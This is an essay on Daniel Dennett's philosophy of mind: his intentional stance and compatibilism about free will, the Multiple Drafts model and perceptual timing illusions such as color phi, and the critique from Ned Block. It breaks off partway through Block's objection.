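# Daniel Dennett on consciousness and free will: can a determined agent be free?

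## What did Dennett set out to explain, and why does determinism seem to threaten freedom?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University for about five decades. He set out to explain how human beings, made of cells that understand nothing, can be conscious agents who act for reasons and answer for their actions. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, quotes his aim of reconciling our view of ourselves as "responsible, free, rational agents" with our view of ourselves as complicated pieces of the physical world.

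Dennett took the terms of the problem from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars distinguished the manifest image, the everyday world of colors, pains, dollars and home runs, from the scientific image, the world of electrons and molecules. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll (2020), Dennett said that people have to learn to move back and forth between the two, and gave the example of voices. A voice is not a part of the body, and it is hard to say what sort of thing it is. Yet we record and recognize voices, and nobody worries about a voice-throat problem the way they worry about the mind-body problem. Dennett told Carroll that consciousness and free will are also real, "but they're not what you think they are."

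Some critics took this as a polite way of denying that consciousness and free will exist. The philosopher Keith Frankish, in his memorial essay *Daniel Dennett*, replied that Dennett asked people only to replace naive ideas of what consciousness and free will must be with better ones. Much of the argument over Dennett's work is about whether what he describes should still be called consciousness or free will.

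Dennett's most important books on consciousness and free will span more than forty years. *Brainstorms* (1978) collected his early essays on mind and psychology, and *Elbow Room* (1984) was his first book on free will. *Consciousness Explained* (1991) presented his Multiple Drafts model, on which consciousness consists of many parallel contents that the brain keeps revising, with no official version. He returned to free will in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), which approached it through evolution, and gave a full-length account of how minds evolved in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). *Just Deserts* (2021) is a debate between Dennett and his co-author Gregg Caruso, a philosopher who denies that we have free will.

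### Functionalism and the three stances

Functionalism is the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the idea with mousetraps. A wooden board with a sprung metal bar and a sheet of glue are both mousetraps because they catch mice. A diamond, however, has to be carbon with a certain crystal structure, so cubic zirconia would not become diamond even if it were harder or clearer. Functionalists think that pains and beliefs are more like mousetraps than diamonds.

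The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the state to end, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. A particular kind of nerve activity may play this role in people, and something else may play it in an octopus, whose brain is very unlike ours, but the octopus would still be in pain. Many philosophers object that this account leaves out how pain feels, and Dennett spent a good part of his career answering them.

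Functionalism appeals to someone who wants to explain free will because, if deciding is also something a system does, nobody has to find a special ingredient in the brain that makes decisions free. One has to work out what a free agent can do, and then ask whether a physical system can do it. Functionalism does not answer that question, since a functionalist could consistently hold that a free agent must sometimes make choices that earlier causes do not fix.

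Dennett was a particular kind of functionalist whose starting point was prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained that someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move in three ways, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, you predict the chess computer's moves from the actual state of its circuits and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so in practice people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine is not plugged in. From the design stance, you ignore the physics and follow the program, assuming every part works. This is much quicker, but the prediction can be wrong if a part fails. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent can still use the intentional stance, treating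 the computer as an agent that has information about the board and wants to win, and asking what the most rational move would be. This assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working, so the prediction can go wrong in more ways, but it may be the only one you can make in time. The choice of stance depends on your purpose. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she improves its program and the physical stance when she repairs it, without contradicting herself.

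People take the intentional stance all the time, toward animals as well as each other. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without studying its brain, because we credit it with beliefs about the cat and the cheese and with the obvious desires. Dennett applied the stance widely, and in the conversation with Carroll he extended it to thermostats, bacteria and even the proteins that carry loads inside cells.

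In 1971 Dennett thought the question of whether a chess computer really believes anything was misplaced, since the predictions are the same whether one speaks of beliefs or of "Intentional whatnots." He later answered more fully that beliefs are real patterns, meaning regularities that make prediction take far less work than tracking every detail.

The intentional stance works regardless of what Dennett called "the determinacy or indeterminacy" of a system's operations. A player who learns that the chess computer is fully deterministic has no reason to stop crediting it with a plan to take her queen. By the same reasoning, determinism would not show that people lack beliefs, desires and reasons for acting. But qualifying for the stance is not enough for free will, since a thermostat also qualifies and nobody thinks that it has free will. Dennett acknowledged this limit from the start, writing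 that it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible.

### Breaking an agent into simpler parts

Talk of beliefs and desires predicts behavior well, but it takes intelligence for granted. A scientist who writes that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has assumed that something in the brain can read it. That reader must have some intelligence of its own, which is what the scientist set out to explain. Philosophers call such an inner reader a homunculus, Latin for "little man." If every homunculus needs a smaller one inside it to do its understanding, the explanation never ends. The behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to avoid this problem by banning all such language from psychology. Dennett compared using it to borrowing money. He thought that scientists should take out these "loans of intelligence"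 and then repay them by explaining the intelligence they had assumed.

A theory can explain intelligence without presupposing it by dividing the work among simpler parts. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes Dennett's account from *Brainstorms*, in which a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first splits the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Each of these is still an intelligent agent, so the programmer splits it into several agents with simpler jobs, and repeats this until the agents at the bottom only add and subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers. A simple machine can do that, so no intelligent agent is left to explain. The intelligence of the whole comes from the organization of parts that have none.

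Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, questioned the rule that the parts must be less clever than the whole. Dennett's argument needs only a weaker rule, that the chain of explanations must end in parts that require no intelligence. A part along the way can be rather clever, as long as it can be broken down in turn.

Dennett kept the method but changed his picture of the parts. In the 1970s he had written of replacing the little man with a committee, but by 2008 he regretted the word because it suggested an orderly office with clear lines of reporting. He now thought that neurons compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks. A computer's power supply feeds every circuit regardless of what it does, so no circuit has anything to lose. Dennett suspected that people dimly sense this difference when they feel that a computer could never care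 about anything, and that the feeling has nothing to do with silicon. He did not conclude that neurons are conscious, and wrote that if they are, then so is athlete's foot.

### The worry from determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any instant, together with the laws of nature, leaves exactly one physically possible future. It does not imply that anybody could predict that future. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* points out, we lack both the knowledge and the intellectual power to work out the future of a deterministic world, so our failure to foresee what people will do is no evidence against determinism.

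Suppose a woman has two job offers and takes the one abroad. It seems to her that she could have taken either. But if determinism is true, the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws of nature, allowed only this outcome, and she had no say in that earlier state or in those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) identifies two separate concerns about cases like hers. One is that she apparently could not have done anything else, an idea philosophers have made precise in the Consequence Argument. The other is that she does not seem to be the ultimate source of her choice, because although her deliberation helped produce it, the causes of that deliberation go back to before she existed.

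Nobody knows whether determinism is true. On the standard interpretation of quantum physics, the laws governing very small particles give only probabilities, but other interpretations are deterministic. Even if there is a little chance among particles, it might not help the woman with the two job offers, because objects as large as people might still behave almost exactly as they would in a deterministic world. Most philosophers therefore ask whether anyone could have free will if determinism were true.

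Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule it out. Both views are about what is possible, so neither implies that we actually have free will. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that we do have free will, and therefore that determinism is false. (The political doctrine of the same name is unrelated.) Free will skeptics hold that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. Some of them reach this conclusion because they think determinism is true. Caruso's skepticism does not depend on determinism, since he argues that we would lack free will in an indeterministic world too.

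Dennett was a compatibilist, and he also held that people do have free will. Most philosophers working today think that free will and determinism are compatible, according to Maden (2024) in *Compatibilism*. Dennett suspected that resistance to this view had more to do with fear than with argument. He told Publishers Weekly in 2003, when discussing *Freedom Evolves*, that people are "terribly afraid of determinism" and that the fear distorts their thinking. This may well be true of many people, but it does not answer the woman's two worries.

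### Two different threats

Popular discussions of free will often confuse the worry about determinism with one from neuroscience. Determinism is a claim about the whole history of the universe, and if it is true, physical causes fix everything we do. The worry from neuroscience is about the last few seconds before an action. Unconscious processes in a person's brain may settle what she will do, and she may become aware of the decision only afterwards, too late for her awareness to make any difference.

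Either could be true without the other. In a deterministic world, conscious thought might still cause every important decision. The chain of causes would then run through the woman's conscious comparison of the two jobs, and she would have taken the other one if the comparison had come out differently. In a world with plenty of real chance, unconscious processes might still settle every choice before anyone became aware of it. The evidence for the two claims also differs. Dennett told Carroll that neuroscientists who train learning programs on brain scans can predict what a person will do ten seconds later, though he warned that many of the patterns such programs find are spurious. A successful prediction of this sort is some evidence that relevant brain activity starts early, but it is hardly evidence for determinism, since we can often predict processes that involve chance.

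The distinction matters for Dennett because his theory of consciousness bears mainly on the worry from neuroscience. Someone who pictures a conscious self giving orders from the center of the brain will be alarmed to learn that the brain begins an action without it. Dennett denied that there is any such center, so he could say that no one had been left out. But the same denial can seem to give up the self that was supposed to be free. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2006) reads him as holding that decentralized brain activity regulates behavior, while the "I" of our inner narration is a by-product. If that is his view, he needs to explain who acts freely. A theory of consciousness also does not obviously address the problem of determinism. Even a complete explanation of how the brain produces awareness would leave open whether a person can be free if her every thought has causes that predate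 her.

### Free will "worth wanting"

The subtitle of *Elbow Room*, *The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting*, shows how Dennett approached that problem. He asked which abilities we would have reason to miss if we lost them, and whether determinism would take them away, without trying to defend everything people have meant by free will. The skeptic Derk Pereboom, who wrote the foreword to Caruso and Dennett's book, describes the free will Dennett defends as a capacity to respond rationally to our natural and social surroundings. This capacity evolved in our species and matures in each of us, so that a normal adult has a lot of it while a small child has little. On this view, freedom doesn't require a soul or a miraculous moment at which it arrives. Dennett told Publishers Weekly that if freedom evolves, it could also go extinct.

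Pereboom grants that this capacity is valuable and thinks Dennett's use of the term "free will" is defensible, but he doubts that it leaves anything to argue about. Hardly anyone believes that determinism would stop people from responding rationally to their surroundings, so if free will means only this ability, compatibilism is true and almost nobody ever disagreed with it. Caruso therefore defines free will as the control over our actions that we would need for basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise just for having acted, apart from any good that blaming or praising does.

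The objection has some force. Dennett cannot refute the incompatibilists just by choosing a definition that leaves them nothing to deny. But he also claimed that the capacity he described is enough to justify holding people responsible, and that we can still speak of what they deserve without believing in basic desert. This is a substantial claim, and Caruso rejects it.

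## How can a brain be conscious if its contents never come together in one place?

We ordinarily think of a conscious observer as located at a single point in space. If fireworks go off in the distance, she sees the flash before she hears the bang because the light reaches her first. In *Temporal anomalies of consciousness*, Dennett (1992) asked what happens to this picture when we look inside her head. Brains take longer to process sights than sounds, which partly offsets sound's slower travel. The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel found that people pressed a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner in response to a sound than to a sight. Sound takes about that long to travel 10 meters, so if a flash and a bang happen together 10 meters away, their signals should become available in the brain at about the same time.

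Pöppel's finish line was the finger on the button. Dennett thought that there is no earlier finish line, somewhere between the ear and the finger, where the person actually hears the bang. If there were one and we knew where it was, we could work out exactly when she heard it. He thought that much confusion about consciousness comes from the natural assumption that such a place exists.

### The Cartesian Theater

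The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes thought that a person becomes conscious of something only when signals from the senses reach the pineal gland, an organ smaller than a pea near the middle of the brain, which passes them on to an immaterial mind. Few scientists or philosophers now believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett argued that many still imagine a central place in the brain where everything comes together for someone to experience. He called this place the Cartesian Theater, and the belief in it Cartesian materialism.

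One problem with the theater is that it needs an audience. If some inner observer has to watch what arrives, we have to explain how that observer sees and understands, which is the homunculus problem again. Another problem is anatomical. When a person watches a moving spot of light, some parts of her brain register its brightness, others its location and others its motion, and they do so at different times. As Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, argued, these results never need to meet. (Marcel Kinsbourne was a neurologist.)

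We can be sure that activity in the retina comes before an experience and that a finger movement comes after it, without there being any exact point in the brain where "before" turns into "after." We can follow signals inward from the eye and trace the commands to the muscles back toward their source, but this doesn't show that there is a finish line where the way in becomes the way out and consciousness happens. Dennett compared this to the Laffer curve in economics, which relates tax rates to revenue. A government collects nothing if it taxes income at 0%, and nothing at 100% because nobody will work. The writer Martin Gardner pointed out that we can infer very little about the middle of the curve from the two ends, so it could have several peaks rather than one best rate.

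Several philosophers objected that Dennett was attacking a view nobody held. Dennett admitted that perhaps no one explicitly endorses Cartesian materialism. But Dennett and Kinsbourne replied to commentators in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992) that people still often find the idea seductive. This is a fair answer if they can show that scientists rely on this idea without noticing. The best place to look is in experiments on events a fraction of a second apart, where researchers may be tempted to ask exactly when something entered consciousness.

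### Many drafts and no final version

Dennett and Kinsbourne called their alternative the Multiple Drafts model. It disagrees with the Cartesian Theater on three points.

The theater and the Multiple Drafts model differ first in what has to happen after part of the brain identifies a feature, such as the color of a spot. In the theater, the result still has to travel to a central place to be seen. In the Multiple Drafts model, the brain only has to identify the feature once, and the result can immediately affect what the person does, says or remembers without being presented again to a more central judge.

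The models also differ on timing. In the theater model, the person experiences contents in the order they arrive. Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted that each event in the brain has a definite time, which scientists could in principle measure, but they denied that these times determine what the person experiences as happening first.

Finally, the theater shows a single program, so there is always a correct answer about what was on stage at any moment. In the Multiple Drafts model, the brain contains many streams of content at once, some of them conflicting. The brain keeps revising these streams, and none is the official version of what the person experienced.

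Because there is no official version, what we find depends partly on when we look. Suppose a driver brakes as a ball rolls into the road. Her foot moves in response to something small and fast in front of the car. If a passenger asks her a second later what happened, she may say that a red ball came from the left. By the next morning she may remember a neat story in which she saw the ball, thought of the child who might be chasing it and then braked. Dennett called such questions probes, which produce different narratives depending on when they come. A very early probe can show how soon the brain detected some feature, but it may also disturb the process that would have followed. By the time of a late probe, there may be nothing left, or only a version that the brain has tidied up. Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask which probe reveals the real stream of consciousness.

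Drafts can still differ in accuracy. The ball was red, so a draft in which it was blue would be wrong about the ball. But under the model, beyond the facts about the ball and her brain, there is not always a further fact about exactly when the redness became conscious.

### The time of a message and the time it describes

Dennett and Kinsbourne used an example from the British Empire to explain how the order in which we experience events could differ from the order of events in the brain. Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty in Belgium in December 1814, but the news traveled slowly, and their armies fought the Battle of New Orleans fifteen days later. In the example, a British official in Calcutta receives a letter about the battle several days before the letter about the treaty. If he went by the order of arrival, he would conclude that the battle came first. But both letters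 are dated, so he can work out the correct order.

Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguished the time at which the brain represents something from the time at which it represents that thing as happening. Similarly, an official reading a letter about an event learns when the event took place from the date written in the letter, which is part of its content, rather than from the day the letter arrived. Most people accept the equivalent distinction for space. When they see one object to the left of another, they don't expect the brain activity for the first to be to the left of the activity for the second.

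The brain does not need to label everything with a time. If all signals from one place take the same route at the same speed, it can correct for the delay by subtracting a constant, and Dennett and Kinsbourne thought it probably does this for some routine adjustments. The timing of incoming signals still matters. For example, to tell whether something is moving left or right, the brain must be sensitive to which part of the eye the light hit first. But once it has worked out the direction, the result can stay the same however long it takes to reach other parts of the brain.

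This distinction is hard to dispute, but it does not rule out every kind of theater. An official in Calcutta could wait for all the letters, put them in order and read the finished history to an audience. Dennett still needed to show that the brain has no such audience.

### Color phi and the cutaneous rabbit

If two spots of light flash one after the other a short distance apart, people see a single spot moving. Cinema depends on this illusion, which is called apparent motion, or phi. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two spots were different colors, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it in 1976. In the version Dennett discussed, a red spot appeared for about 150 milliseconds and, after a gap of about 50 milliseconds, a green spot appeared nearby. People reported seeing one spot that moved and abruptly changed from red to green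 about halfway across.

The spot seems to turn green before it reaches the place where the green light flashes, even though the brain cannot add the change of color until it has received information about the green light.

People see ordinary apparent motion just as clearly and smoothly when they can't predict its direction. *Postdiction* (Shimojo, 2014) reviews evidence for this from displays in which the second spot appeared at random on the left or the right. The result counts against the explanation that people simply learn what is coming when a display repeats many times. The brain must have used information about the second spot to produce the apparent path toward it. Shimojo calls such effects postdictive, meaning that a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one.

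Another example is an illusion of touch that Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972 and called the cutaneous rabbit. Mechanical tappers on a person's arm might deliver five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels a series of evenly spaced hops, as if a small animal were running up the arm. Some hops seem to land where there is no tapper. But if the taps stop after the first five, the person feels all five at the wrist. So where the person feels the second tap depends on taps that come later.

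Shimojo describes a simpler version with three taps at equal intervals of 40 to 200 milliseconds. The first two are at the same spot and the third is farther along the arm, but the second feels displaced toward the third.

These illusions rule out a simple theater in which each signal becomes conscious the moment it arrives and nothing can change it afterward. A defender of the theater can respond in two ways.

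### Orwellian and Stalinesque revision

Suppose you went to a party on Sunday, and on Monday somebody tampered with your memory so that you now recall a woman in a hat who was never there. You did not see her on Sunday, however vividly you remember her. Dennett called this kind of revision Orwellian, after the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's novel *1984*, which rewrites records of the past. A Stalinesque revision would instead alter the experience itself, which you would then remember correctly. The name refers to the show trials of Stalin's government, which staged false events and recorded them accurately.

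Over hours or days, we can usually tell whether a memory changed after an experience or the experience itself was false. Dennett then considered a case that takes about a second. A woman without glasses runs past you, and a second later an old memory of someone similar, who wore glasses, contaminates your memory of her. You sincerely report that she wore glasses. Perhaps you first saw her without them and your memory then changed. Or perhaps the old memory affected your vision as you processed the sight of her, so that you hallucinated the glasses from the beginning. Either way, you would give the same report and be equally sure of it.

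Color phi allows the same two explanations. On the Stalinesque account, the brain keeps the red spot out of consciousness until information about the green one arrives. It then adds the motion and the change of color, and only the edited sequence becomes conscious, much as broadcasters delay a live program by a few seconds to remove obscenities. On the Orwellian account, the person is first conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one. Almost at once, her brain replaces her memory of the two spots with a memory of one moving spot.

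The Stalinesque account might seem easy to test, since it requires a delay. The green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one, so the person could not become conscious of the red spot for at least that long. Dennett imagined asking people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot, and finding that they press it just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows. Responses under conscious control happen almost as fast as nerves and muscles allow, which leaves little room for a hidden 200-millisecond delay. The result would look like strong evidence that people were conscious of the stationary red spot before the green one could have any influence.

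But a Stalinesque theorist can say that people began to press the button before they were conscious of the red spot. Their decision to follow the instructions had set up an unconscious process that detected red and started the movement. They then became conscious of the edited sequence, and are mistaken only in thinking that they pressed the button because they consciously saw red. The Orwellian theorist says instead that they had an experience and forgot it. The people themselves cannot settle the matter, because they would have the same memories and convictions in either case.

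Many people would conclude that one account is true but that we cannot find out which. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took this view of such timing questions, and wrote that the problem is "methodological," "not a metaphysical one." Dennett and Kinsbourne made the stronger claim that there is no fact about which account is true. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that the two theorists could agree about everything that happens in the brain, including when and where the false content first appears. They would differ only over whether to call that point "before" or "after" the experience, and these words don't refer to anything if the brain has no finish line where content becomes conscious.

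The argument is that removing the finish line removes the only thing that could have made one account true and the other false. This is better than it may first appear, because it doesn't assume that whatever we cannot measure is unreal. Whether it succeeds depends on whether something else could make one account true and the other false. Dennett tied consciousness closely to its effects on memory and later action, and an experience that lasts a tenth of a second and leaves no trace has hardly any such effects.

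Forgotten experiences are a harder case for Dennett. The neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper pointed out that under drugs such as scopolamine, the brain processes behind awareness may operate without those needed to recall it later. If a patient groaned and complained during an operation but remembered nothing the next day, we would hardly say she had felt no pain. Dennett could agree, since the pain had many effects at the time. The supposed glimpse of a still red spot differs because its only obvious effect is the button press, which both theorists can explain. Critics who think an experience has a felt quality apart from its effects will still insist that the glimpse either happened or did not.

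Dennett and Kinsbourne thought that the ordinary assumption about order fails only for events within a few hundred milliseconds of each other. They did not deny that if you count silently from one to five, you think "one" before you think "two." In the debate about free will, their argument therefore raises doubts about exact timings of conscious intentions, such as those the physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to obtain, but it gives no reason to doubt that someone who weighs two job offers for a week thinks about them before she chooses.

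### Metacontrast

Dennett and Kinsbourne also drew support from experiments on metacontrast, in which an experimenter flashes a disk for about 30 milliseconds and then a ring that fits closely around the place where the disk was. People report seeing only the ring, but they do better than chance when guessing whether there were one or two stimuli. A Stalinesque theorist would say that the ring stopped the disk from becoming conscious, while an Orwellian theorist would say that people saw the disk and immediately forgot it.

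Dennett and Kinsbourne proposed that when a lot happens in a short time, the brain makes simplifying assumptions. It first registers that something with a round outline has appeared, then almost immediately receives good evidence of a ring in that position. Without separate evidence of a disk, it concludes that there was only a ring. They saw no need to say whether the person was conscious of the disk for an instant.

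One critic objected that this explanation leaves out important details of metacontrast and so does not fit the data. The detail that fits worst is probably the effect of the interval between the two shapes. Enns and Di Lollo (2000) describe a U-shaped curve, in which people see the disk clearly when the ring follows very soon or very late, but miss it at intermediate intervals. If the disk vanished just because the brain had too little time to gather separate evidence for it, we would expect people to miss it most often when the ring followed soonest, but they see it clearly then.

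According to Enns and Di Lollo, one family of theories explains the curve by supposing that each shape sets off both fast, brief neural activity and slower, longer-lasting activity. The fast activity from the ring can catch up with the slower activity from the disk and inhibit it, but only if the ring comes at the right moment. This explanation is much more precise than Dennett and Kinsbourne's.

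The critic also argued that there are good theoretical reasons to prefer the Stalinesque account. The two-channel theory does seem to favor it, since it naturally suggests that the ring interrupts the processing of the disk before anyone sees the disk. But an Orwellian theorist could accept the theory and say that the disk's fast activity had already produced a very brief experience. The curve shows when the interference happens, but not whether that is before or after consciousness, unless we already know which brain activity is conscious. So the objection is a serious problem for Dennett and Kinsbourne's explanation of metacontrast, but much less of a problem for their claim that no fact decides between the two accounts.

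### How later events change earlier ones

Since 1992, psychologists have found many more postdictive effects. Shinsuke Shimojo describes one from an experiment he ran with Yukiyasu Kamitani. They briefly showed people a large grid and then applied a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, over the visual cortex. If the pulse came 67 to 200 milliseconds after the grid, people saw a blank patch in it. When a striped pattern appeared between backgrounds of two different colors, the patch took on the color of the second background. The brain had apparently filled a gap in an earlier picture with information from a later one.

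Shimojo puts the usual limit for effects in perception at around 100 to 200 milliseconds and lists four kinds of mechanism that might produce them. In one, the brain revises a memory, which is close to Dennett's Orwellian account. So scientists still treat memory revision as one of several possible explanations they might test.

Günaydın, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration*, studied a version of the rabbit illusion that uses flashes and beeps. A flash with a beep was followed by a beep alone, then by another flash with a beep. People often reported an illusory middle flash between the two real ones. In the reverse illusion, the middle event was a flash without a beep, and people often missed it. The 32 participants had each illusion in about 40% of trials when the flashes and beeps were in sync, and less often when they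 were 225 milliseconds out of sync. The researchers sometimes changed the direction of the flashes so that people could not guess where the last one would be.

They then compared mathematical models of how the brain might combine the signals. In the best model, the brain uses the final flash and beep when it estimates whether the flashes and beeps have a common cause. A version that ignored the final pair predicted too few illusions, although it fit the data as a whole almost as well. This supports the idea that the brain interprets a short sequence as a whole. The result fits equally well whether the brain finishes that interpretation before the person is conscious of the middle flash or the interpretation replaces an earlier experience.

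Other results make the Stalinesque account harder to defend. In the 2025 experiment *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion*, 33 people watched flashes separated by either 250 or 500 milliseconds, and the visual rabbit illusion appeared in both groups. If the brain always waits for the last flash before anything becomes conscious, it must sometimes wait half a second. People can press a button in much less time than that, so many of their apparently conscious reactions would have to begin unconsciously. The researchers suggest that attention plays a part at these longer intervals, so the slow illusion may have a different cause from the fast one.

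Some scientists nevertheless defend a delay. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (2022) presents a model in which the brain gathers information for several hundred milliseconds before a conscious episode occurs. The length of the gathering period depends on how long a run of important stimuli lasts. The model also reproduces findings about which targets people notice in a rapid series of images. Evidence of this kind could be a reason to prefer the Stalinesque account. If a theory with a distinct conscious stage explained a wide range of results better than theories without one, we would have reason to believe in that stage, even if color phi alone could never reveal it.

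Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) reply to Dennett more directly in *The color phi phenomenon*. They built networks of very simple simulated neurons. In a network of four, two signals that came close together could produce responses in the reverse order. A larger network with random connections produced something like color phi without being trained to. The researchers concluded that the illusion may be a by-product of how such networks process signals, and that by itself it has nothing to do with consciousness. They also argued that if perception is physical, activity somewhere in the brain must at some point match the moving, color-changing spot.

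Dennett could accept most of this. Dennett and Kinsbourne discussed MT, an area of the visual cortex that responds to both real and apparent motion, and allowed that activity there might be the brain's conclusion that something moved. They denied only that there is a further question of whether this conclusion comes before or after the experience. The simulations make the illusion less mysterious, but they also weaken it as evidence for any particular theory of consciousness, including Dennett's. If a small network with no consciousness can produce the effect, the effect alone cannot show that the brain has no single point where its contents become conscious.

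### Fame in the brain

In *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2001), Dennett suggested that becoming conscious is more like becoming famous than like appearing on television. A television appearance begins at a definite moment, while fame means having a large and lasting effect on other people. Contents in the brain compete for influence in a similar way, and the conscious ones are those that gain enough influence over what the person says, does and remembers.

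Comparing consciousness to fame explains why Dennett thought that consciousness has no exact starting point. Andy Warhol joked that in the future everyone would be famous for fifteen minutes, but fame that short is hardly fame at all, and nobody could be famous for a tenth of a second. Whether an event on Monday made someone famous depends partly on what happens on Tuesday. Likewise, whether a content was conscious can depend on its later effects. Fame also comes in degrees, so some contents may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious.

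This brought Dennett close to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars suggested that many specialized processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists developed this into the global neuronal workspace theory. On their account, a sudden, self-sustaining surge of activity called ignition begins the broadcast, and long-range connections between frontal, parietal and other areas carry the content. Dennett welcomed the theory. He thought that consciousness consists in this wide availability, and he warned against thinking that the broadcast causes a further event in which the person becomes conscious.

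In 1992, Dennett and Kinsbourne considered an idea similar to ignition, that a content becomes conscious when its activity passes some threshold across much of the brain. They thought this had much to recommend it. But they argued that it would bring back the Cartesian Theater, with a moment rather than a place as the finish line, if anyone took the order in which contents pass the threshold to be the order in which a person experiences them. A scientist with good instruments could measure which content passed the threshold first. For the person to experience them in that order, her brain would have to detect the order too, and it might get it wrong.

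I think this works as an argument about order, but it supports their claim about color phi less well. The Orwellian and Stalinesque theorists disagree about whether a still red spot was ever conscious. If ignition is what makes a content conscious, and happens suddenly, then there is a fact about whether the still red spot ignited before the green one had any effect. So a successful workspace theory of this kind could make the dispute a scientific question. Dennett would have to reply that ignition is gradual or varied enough to leave some cases with no clear answer, or that a brief ignition with no lasting effects does not amount to fame.

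A recent experiment suggests that consciousness depends only loosely on when a stimulus appears. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) showed people a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds, preceded and followed by strings of symbols that made it very hard to see. About 215 milliseconds after the word disappeared, people heard a spoken word. When the spoken word was related to the written one, such as "porcupine" after "hedgehog," they were better at detecting and naming the written word. They were no better at saying whether it had been in capitals or where on the screen it had appeared.

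The researchers take this as support for theories such as the global workspace. They think the symbols erased the visual details but left an unconscious trace of the word's meaning, and the spoken word gave that trace a second chance to spread through the brain. The result also fits Dennett's view, because a later probe seems to have helped determine what people were conscious of. But it doesn't settle the older dispute, because an Orwellian theorist could say that people saw the word for an instant and forgot it, and that the spoken word helped them recover part of the memory.

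The largest direct test of the workspace theory so far compared it with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. A group of independent laboratories, the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, recorded their brain activity by three methods, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

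The results supported only some of each theory's predictions. Areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was there, as integrated information theory had predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization among those areas that the theory also required. Frontal areas carried some information about what people saw, as the workspace theory had predicted, but little about certain plainly visible features. The workspace theory had also predicted a second ignition when the image disappeared, which the researchers generally did not find. Its defenders can reply that nothing in the task gave people a reason to attend to the disappearance. But looking for ignition can't settle the argument about color phi until someone shows that ignition reliably tracks what people experience.

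## Does the account leave out what experience is like?

Suppose neuroscientists found that ignition, the sudden surge of brain activity described in the workspace theory, happens exactly when people say they are conscious of something. They might then explain how a driver sees a red light, brakes, remembers the light and talks about it later. Many philosophers think this would still leave out the main thing, which is how the light looks to her, or how it feels when she burns her hand. An account of how her brain handles information could explain everything she says and does without explaining why any of it feels like anything to her.

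This objection is more serious for Dennett than any complaint about the details of his model, because he explained consciousness entirely by the influence that mental contents gain over speech, action and memory. If experience is something more than this influence, his theory explains something other than consciousness.

### Access and phenomenal consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block thinks people use the word "consciousness" for several things and often confuse them. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, used the term "phenomenal consciousness" for experience itself. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block admitted that he could not define this without circularity and could only point to examples. He called a state access-conscious if the person can use its content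 as a premise in reasoning and in rationally controlling what she does and says. Of these uses, he gave speech the least weight, because he wanted animals such as chimpanzees to qualify.

Experience and access usually occur together, so Block looked for cases in which one occurs without the other. In one example, you are deep in conversation when you realize at noon that a pneumatic drill outside has been making a deafening noise for some time. Block thinks that you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

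Block based his example of access without experience on blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do this only when somebody prompts them with a few options. Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who learns to prompt himself. The thought that there is an X on his blind side simply comes to him, and he can reason from it, although he says he doesn't see any X. Block claimed only that the idea makes sense, not that such people exist.

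In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block used distinctions of this kind to argue that Dennett's theory is false of some kinds of consciousness and banal as an account of others.

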